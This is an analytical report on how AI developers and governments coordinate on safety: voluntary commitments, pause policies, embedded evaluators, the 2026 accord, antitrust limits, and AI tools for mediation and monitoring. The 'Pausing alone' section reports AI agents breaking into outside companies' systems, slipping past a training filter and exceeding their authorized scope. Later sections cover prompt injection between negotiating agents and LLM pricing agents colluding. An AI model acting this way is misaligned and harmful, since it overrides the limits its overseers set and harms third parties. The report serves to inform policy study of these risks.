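The Biden administration obtained the first commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to test products inside and outside the company before release, guard against hackers and disloyal staff, label AI-generated content and share information about risks.

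The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the companies' promises as immediate steps while the government worked on regulation. Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed some duties, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of powerful models before release.

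In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero, so a low score may mean only that outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise.

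In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety policy that said at what point a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that point. Twenty companies eventually signed. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 that had published policies by the end of 2025. The research group SaferAI graded those 12 against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from risk management in other industries, and none scored above 35 per cent. SaferAI's criteria were stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could get a poor grade without breaking its promise.

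It is also hard to tell when a developer has broken the commitment. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking it by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. Google had labelled the March version experimental, and nobody had the job of deciding whether the commitment covered experimental releases.

### Policies with an exit

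Under most of the published policies, if a model reaches a stated capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before continuing. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities.

A promise of this kind depends on what the company's own models can do, regardless of what its rivals do. A firm that keeps it while the other four race ends up with −2.5, so companies had reason to add exceptions. Anthropic's 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms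 the risk has changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In place of the pledge, it promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety work.

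Chris Painter of METR told *Time* he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Pausing only from a clear lead is also a problem because if all five firms are level, none of them will pause, however dangerous the race has become. A promise to pause if the other four do would be worth 1.5 to each firm and would not require a lead. But Anthropic was right that a company that pauses alone gives up more than it gains, and one that keeps a promise to do so may not survive.

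The exit clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are closer to a conditional promise, but a loose one, because each company decides for itself whether a rival has fallen short. If all five firms had such a clause, one bad release, or a convincing rumour of one, could free them all from their commitments.

### Pausing alone

Transformer's headline for Anthropic's change of policy was *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). It turned out to be premature.

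In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By September more than 1,300 people had signed, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

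The statement commits nobody to slowing down. The best reason for signing it anyway came from John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who said it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Common knowledge is valuable if the companies are in an assurance game, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, signatures don't change what each company gains by racing.

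Some evidence on this came in the same month. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests. Both companies then held back some of their work:

- OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
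- Anthropic halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent slipped past a filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India quoted its promise to pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. OpenAI later shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, as Reuters reported.

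OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while its safety work continued, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

So companies do sometimes slow down alone, which is evidence against the view that racing is always their best choice. A firm in the five-firm example would also slow down if carrying on led to losses of more than 2.5 from lawsuits, departing customers or damage to its own systems. But this restraint is narrow, because each pause followed an incident that had already embarrassed the company, and each company decided what to pause and when to resume. A few weeks' delay also does a company much less harm than letting a rival take a lead that can't be closed. The pauses are evidence that companies will stop to repair a fault in their own controls, but they give little indication of whether a company would hold back a model that worked as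 intended just because it would speed up the race.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development. ABC News reports that he wanted the leading companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Governments would help the companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

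There are strong reasons to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and much of the risk depends on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research sells evaluation services, but other organizations had already made the same argument.

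Anthropic acted first, in October, when it gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that METR could publish without prior approval, with only limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

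Three weeks later, METR published its first assessment, which was more heavily redacted. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on how fast the race is going. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers have to trust METR for much of the argument, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and the same conflict between verification and secrecy kept states from accepting arms inspectors.

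Anthropic's other choices raise a question about independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to work as an evaluator, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people running the joint business may feel more dependent on Anthropic.

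OpenAI announced four pilot assessments on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months to examine four claims, including that training didn't reward models for secretly working against their developers and that monitors would detect reasoning of that kind. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

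This work is useful, but the assessors can't do everything an employee could. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that nobody could read the company's internal messages. If someone not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

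The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but noted that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey and wanted to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, all closely involved in METR's report on that attack, said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may have a grievance, but they also know how the company handles outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had publicly promised them employee-like access.

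Apollo's terms make it hard for a company to hide that it has withheld information, and other schemes could copy this safeguard. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

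None of these evaluators can stop a training run or fine anybody. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if its findings barely influence decisions about development.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

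The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company agreed to. The company monitors its models during training and use for problems such as dangerous biological knowledge or attempts to enter other systems. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and sees that problems get fixed.

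The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a standard that the industry applies to itself but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

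Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord doesn't say who may serve as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help to design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of the assessment. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is still valid. Chemical companies' management systems also passed outside audits without any discernible effect on emissions.

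The accord's bigger gap is that none of its four layers limits how large a training run may be or how fast capabilities may advance. All four concern whether a company can detect and fix problems in its models, so the six companies could satisfy every auditor and continue racing. Better controls are still worth having because they make each firm's accidents less likely, but they don't change the payoffs that keep the firms racing.

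At a meeting on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set dates for the accord's main goals, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes as nonbinding. CNA gives the details:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
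| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models in critical areas |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. But companies can satisfy them without doing much, since a committee can meet once and learn little.

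By early December, METR was working inside Anthropic, and that work had produced one published assessment. OpenAI had signed up its four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company counts the pilots towards its commitments under the accord. thezvi found that claim plausible and, for that reason, worrying. Altman had promised employee-like access two weeks before the accord, which asks only for independent assessments. A company that has made a strong promise on its own and a weaker one jointly with others can cite the weaker one when asked about its progress.

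### Laws that carry a penalty

A law can bind companies that are unwilling to make voluntary commitments. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. This makes a company's own promises legally binding, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Illinois has passed a law requiring the companies it covers to undergo audits, which the accord's signatories agreed to voluntarily.

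A million-dollar penalty is too small to deter a company that earns tens of billions a year. The law may matter more because it makes companies disclose information and gives officials a reason to ask for more. But it could also discourage candour, since a company that must follow whatever it publishes has a reason to be vague.

Older laws also apply. American consumer law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be breaking the law, even if the promise was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet ruled on that allegation. If the state wins, other AI companies will know that such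 incidents can lead to legal liability as well as bad publicity.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

An AI company may slow down on its own, but if it agrees with its competitors that they will all slow down, they may be breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering whether they did any good. An agreement to make models weaker and release them later looks rather like an agreement to limit output.

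Any of the five firms can legally hold back alone, but it loses 2.5 by doing so. All five would benefit from an agreement in which each holds back only because the others have agreed to, but they might be taken to court for it.

A good motive is not much of a defence under competition law. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would make buildings unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument and said that such exceptions were a matter for Congress. European authorities have been more flexible. In 1999 the European Commission allowed the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to agree to stop producing the least efficient ones, because the agreement benefited buyers and the environment. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete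 on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Both agreements kept a possible product off the market, and the Commission judged them by their effects on people outside the agreement.

American companies have a few lawful ways to cooperate. They can jointly ask the government for a law and then obey it. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies in 2020. A 1984 law reduces the damages that registered research partnerships risk, though it would be poorly suited to an agreement to do less research. Congress could also write a new exemption limited to AI safety. The accord can't create an exemption, because a president's signature on a voluntary document doesn't change the Sherman Act.

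Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. This is true of embedded evaluators and most of the accord, since each company can carry out those steps alone. It is less clearly true of the limits on the rate of progress that Amodei hoped for, which he wanted the government to help arrange. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, which is ordinary for an industry. Their antitrust position would be weaker if they began to discuss release dates.

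### Whom a slower race would protect

Competition law exists partly because established firms like rules that keep newcomers out. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including Doctorow (2026) and Horowitz (2026), who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

A $5 million audit would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $20 million 25%. The companies that write the standards will also know which ones they already meet. Desai favours more auditing but worries that the process could be too expensive for smaller developers to take part. Fishing has a precedent, since regulators often gave the first catch shares to boats already in the fishery.

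One reply is that a rule can exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A second reply is that a limit on the most advanced systems restricts the leaders first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, the leader slows down while its rival catches up, and so loses its lead. The second reply is only partly right, because the rival in this pattern is another giant. A start-up with no hope of training a leading AI model gains nothing when the leader slows down.

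A rule can also be necessary even if a company profits from it. DuPont expected to make money from CFC replacements when it supported limits on CFCs, and the ozone layer still needed protecting. It makes more sense to look at what a proposed rule restricts. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict the companies now calling for pacing. The critics would have a good case if those companies also asked for a licence requirement for selling or sharing much smaller models, because that would restrict their competitors.

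## Using AI systems to negotiate, arbitrate and monitor

Some agreements fail because negotiating and monitoring them costs too much. If this work cost each of the five firms 1.6 a period, it would outweigh the 1.5 that each gains from full restraint. If AI systems could do the same work for 0.3, each firm would keep 1.2. AI might also catch more violations. If the chance of detection rose from 25 to 80 per cent, the penalty needed to deter racing would fall from 10 to just over 3.

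The most detailed proposal is Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026). Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that an AI could read far more than a human negotiator and could hear secrets without passing them on. It describes six tools, starting with those it thinks are easiest to build:

| Tool | What the AI would do | Main unsolved problem |
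| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast facilitation | Interview up to 300 people privately and redraft a proposal until most can accept it | People who lie or try to manipulate the AI |
| Automated negotiation | Bargain for each party through a neutral mediator | Making each delegate faithful to the party it represents |
| Cheap arbitration | Collect evidence, decide a dispute and order payment | Proving neutrality, and judging evidence from the physical world |
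| Background networking | Search private profiles for people who could usefully work or trade together | Protecting privacy without sheltering criminals |
| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's public claims with its confidential records | Doctored records and false alarms |
| Confidential monitoring | Examine one party's secrets and report only whether it kept a promise | Preventing leaks |

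### Common ground among citizens

The best evidence is for facilitation. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people with different political views find a statement they can all endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in Britain.

In a typical session, five people each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. The group ranked them and criticized the winner, and the system wrote new versions.

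The researchers also formed 75 groups of six in which one member acted as mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest lead over non-professional mediators, though the machine took seconds rather than minutes.

Groups were less divided after using the machine. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about 8 percentage points, equivalent to roughly 4 people in 100 switching to the majority side. Views did not converge in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have mattered. The mediator may not have had to be an AI, though, because an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged in much the same way when the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

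An online assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, gave similar results. Opinions shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions, but not on Brexit.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that it is already hard to check whether a statement fairly summarizes 1,000 opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten and combining the groups' statements in stages, so that participants can inspect each step. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that people still have to read, write and come back, however fast the mediator works, and proposes AI representatives to deliberate for them.

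Endorsing a statement about the voting age doesn't oblige anybody to do anything. All five firms could sincerely endorse a statement that restraint is better than a race, and each would still gain by racing.

### Mediating a dispute

Few studies test AI mediators on people with opposed interests. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) comes closer than most. In the study, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball shirt, and a language model played the customer. The two sides disagreed about a refund, two hostile reviews and who should apologize. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how well the deal matched the priorities they had stated beforehand, but got no bonus if either side walked away.

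| Mediator | Disputes that ended without a deal |
| --- | --- |
| AI | 47.3% |
| None | 54.2% |
| Human (untrained) | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. With about 50 disputes in each group, the results are compatible with the AI preventing anywhere from 8 fewer to 30 more failures per 100 disputes than the human mediators. The AI did calm the sellers down, judging by another language model's ratings of their messages. It also suggested trade-offs far more often than the human mediators, but its advantage in finding deals that suited both sides was only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

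Other tests are less like real conflicts. *ProMediate* (2025) uses a language model to play the people in the negotiation, and *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) had 38 students prepare for a simulated quarrel between roommates.

### Sending a delegate

In Forethought's design for automated negotiation, you tell an AI delegate what you want, and it asks questions until it understands your priorities. It then negotiates with the other side's delegate through a neutral mediator, which can receive confidential information from both sides and looks for a deal that everyone would accept. Your delegate brings you the proposal and explains what you would have to give up to get more.

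The delegate has to serve your real interests, and Forethought considers this unsolved because AI systems may learn to please people in the short term instead. It also has to resist the other side, because a delegate that takes orders from the opposing side is worse than none. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. One tactic was prompt injection, in which an agent hides commands in its messages for the other agent to obey.

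Friendly agents in the competition reached deals more often, but on less favourable terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings without human supervision. The more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. A firm that expects to have the weaker agent may therefore refuse to let it negotiate, even if delegating would help the group.

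Skilled bargaining can also be wasteful. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites agents trained on eBay data that outperformed human buyers by making more aggressive opening offers and bargaining longer. If both sides used such agents, they might spend more effort dividing the same gain.

### A limit on every mediator

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that better negotiators can't solve every bargaining problem. They considered a buyer and a seller who each keep their valuation private and can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

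Suppose a country wants to pay its neighbour to close a polluting power station. Closure is worth 2 or 10 to the country and costs the neighbour 0 or 8. The two values are equally likely, as are the two costs, and each side knows only its own figure. Closure produces a net gain unless it is worth 2 and costs 8.

A mediator who wants every worthwhile closure has to ensure that lying is never more profitable than telling the truth. A neighbour whose cost is 8 closes the station only when the country's value is 10, which is half the time. It needs at least 8 for closing, so it must receive at least 4 on average. A neighbour whose cost is 0 could collect the same average by claiming that its cost is 8, so an honest answer has to earn it at least that much. The mediator therefore has to pay the neighbour at least 4 on average, whatever its cost.

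The country won't pay that much. If closure is worth 2 to it, it gets closure half the time and will pay at most 1 on average. If closure is worth 10, the country could claim it is worth only 2. It would then get closure half the time, which is worth 5, pay an average of 1 and be 4 better off. If it tells the truth, it gets closure every time, which is worth 10, so the mediator can charge it at most 6 without making lying the better choice. The average of 1 and 6 is 3.5, which leaves the mediator 0.5 short.

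So an outsider has to add 0.5, or some worthwhile closures won't happen. The loss can be modest, since a fixed price of 9 needs no subsidy and secures six-sevenths of the possible gain. But in 1990 George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that the problem can be much worse when a project needs the consent of many people, as escaping a multipolar trap often does.

Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by lying to a mediator, and hopes to design mediators that make this rare. An AI might also avoid the theorem's limits by checking what the parties say. If it could inspect the power station's accounts, the neighbour's cost would no longer be private. Hale and Gratch's mediators had a similar advantage because they could see both sides' stated priorities, which rivals would normally hide.

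### Deciding who broke the agreement

Forethought imagines a contract clause that sends disputes to an AI arbitrator. Both parties first confirm how the AI interprets the terms. If they later disagree, the AI collects documents and records, interviews each side, considers the case from several viewpoints and gives its reasons. It could then release money held in escrow. The loser could pay a small fee for another review, or more for a human one, and could ultimately go to court.

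A limited form of AI arbitration is already available. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone (AAA-ICDR (2025)). Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association was the first major arbitration body to use AI to generate awards, that it trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, and that using it is voluntary. The AI drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it, changes it if necessary and issues it.

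These conditions are favourable because courts generally enforce arbitration awards and the arbitrator doesn't have to inspect a building or question a witness. Forethought considers conflicting evidence about the physical world an open problem, since an AI has only the evidence that people or sensors give it, and a party can use another AI to forge photographs or messages. It suggests starting with entirely digital disputes.

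*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested five language models on 259 disputed bets from the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers asked the models to use only information available before each ruling, then compared their answers with the decisions of the token holders who settle these disputes. One model agreed with only 71 per cent of the rulings. But agreement is a questionable measure of accuracy, because the token holders may have ruled wrongly in some cases, such as the dispute over whether Zelensky wore a suit.

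Neutrality is also hard to prove. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a model could change its verdict when asked to judge the same pair of answers repeatedly, and that models may favour whichever answer comes first. At one common setting, the models were consistent with themselves 86 per cent of the time. Repeating the test can average out random changes, and an arbitrator could consider the two sides' cases in both orders to offset any bias towards the first. But different models disagree, so the choice of model could decide a case. Rivals who don't trust each other would therefore have to agree on a model first.

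### Monitoring without seeing

Forethought's confidential monitor would let one company prove something to another without sharing its files. The two companies would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it would answer, such as whether the first company had exceeded a limit on training. The auditor would read the first company's data and ask for anything that seemed missing. It would then report its conclusions to both companies, say how much it trusted the evidence and delete the data. The zero-knowledge test for nuclear warheads has the same aim, but it checks one physical object, whereas an AI auditor would have to understand an entire organization.

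Forethought thinks this would be hard to build, because the most useful versions need to be extremely reliable. A company could give the auditor doctored files or a convincing copy of its computer system. Both sides also need to know which program is running and that it can't send secrets out. Confidential computing may not yet guarantee either of these against a government.

The forum essay *LLMs as trusted mediators* applies the idea to negotiations between rival AI developers. Each developer would send its real position to a language model on secure hardware. The model would reveal only whether a deal was possible and, if so, on what minimum terms. If the negotiation failed, the model would delete everything. The essay presents this as an untested sketch, written with the help of an AI.

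Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if a party can ask enough questions. Suppose a developer would accept a pause of some maximum length, which it keeps secret and which is below 1,000 days. A rival could first propose 500 days, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. It would find the exact limit within ten proposals. To prevent this, the system would have to limit the number of proposals or bind a party to any of its proposals that the other side accepts.

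### Helping the wrong people cooperate

A tool that helps five firms avoid a dangerous race could also help them avoid a price war. A price war is a multipolar trap for the firms too, but escaping it would leave their customers paying higher prices.

Software can learn to do this without a mediator. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They tried different prices, kept track of what had been profitable and, after hundreds of thousands of rounds, settled on prices well above the competitive level. With two firms, they captured about 85 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made, and with four they captured 56 per cent. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the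 other cut its own in response, and both then gradually raised their prices again. This retaliation is much like the threat that sustains restraint when the five firms meet repeatedly.

Real markets don't stay the same for hundreds of thousands of rounds, but language models need far fewer. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 quickly reached high prices in a similar market, and that harmless-looking changes to its instructions affected how high the prices went. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that AI sellers colluded more when they could send one another messages. Outside the laboratory, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. They found that where two stations competed,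 profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

Forethought also warns that confidential tools could help criminals, AI companies colluding against the public, or a small group planning a coup. But it argues that such tools will probably be built anyway, that society may need them to get through the transition to advanced AI safely, and that they could help large groups defend themselves against small ones. It wants developers to choose "defence-favoured" designs, and thinks openly run facilitation has little potential for misuse.

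That distinction is still vague. Forethought gives examples but no test that a developer could apply to a new tool, and says it isn't yet confident which designs are best. A mediator can't draw the distinction from the parties' preferences either, because the people a cartel harms aren't part of the negotiation. The difficulty is greatest for confidential monitoring, because the secrecy that makes it acceptable to rivals would also make it useful to a cartel.

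One possible rule is to publish the terms of every agreement and keep only the evidence secret. Arms treaties often work this way, but a price-fixing cartel couldn't, because publishing its terms would expose the collusion. The rule would bind companies that offer mediation as a service, but not plotters who run a freely available model on their own computers.

### Who is building these tools

Public deliberation has received much attention. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme paid ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams, criticized their shared assumptions and called for alternatives from outside the technology industry. Stanford University's platform runs video discussions, encourages quiet participants to speak and intervenes when people are rude. *Understanding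 what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes how researchers used it with groups of 8 to 10 people in six middle-income countries.

Companies are paying for software that negotiates for them. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart began using software from the firm Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff had no time to handle individually.

Work on cooperation between AI agents is mostly at the research stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, funds studies and helped run a 2024 contest for AI agents whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a £50 million programme, Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf.

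Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration without much encouragement. It is less hopeful that they will pay for confidential monitoring, which may need a large investment before it works and would benefit many people who hadn't paid for it. Forethought therefore wants governments and philanthropists to fund that work.

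## Finding out whether a mechanism worked

Suppose twenty countries discuss a treaty to cut pollution by 20 per cent in five years. Ten of them are already closing old power stations and would make that cut anyway, so they sign. The other ten have no plans to cut and stay out. Five years later, every member has complied by cutting pollution by 20 per cent, and outsiders' pollution hasn't changed. Someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that the treaty cut members' pollution by 20 per cent, even though it had no effect.

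Researchers call this error selection bias. The countries that join a treaty differ from those that don't in ways that affect the result. Compliance rates can also make a treaty look worse than it is. If ten countries that would not have cut pollution at all promise to cut it by 50 per cent and manage only 30, none has complied, but the treaty has reduced their pollution by 30 per cent. To judge a mechanism, one has to estimate what the parties would have done without it.

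### Easy promises

In the early 1990s several scholars noticed that states kept most of their treaties although hardly anyone enforced them. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that breaches usually came from vague wording, weak administration or economic upheaval, and seldom from deliberate cheating. They recommended advice, openness and help with settling disputes instead of punishment.

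Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the record of compliance but disagreed with the recommendation drawn from it. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in her district than in one that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

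On this view, the important measure of a treaty is its "depth of cooperation", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In an example by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. So if states dislike punishing one another, they will sign shallow treaties and comply with them very well.

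Some arms treaties fit this account. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. The Washington Naval Treaty required much more of its members, and they broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated systematically. Downs and colleagues also attribute part of the success of the equipment rules for oil tankers to enforcement, since each day a ship was detained in port cost its operator about $20,000.

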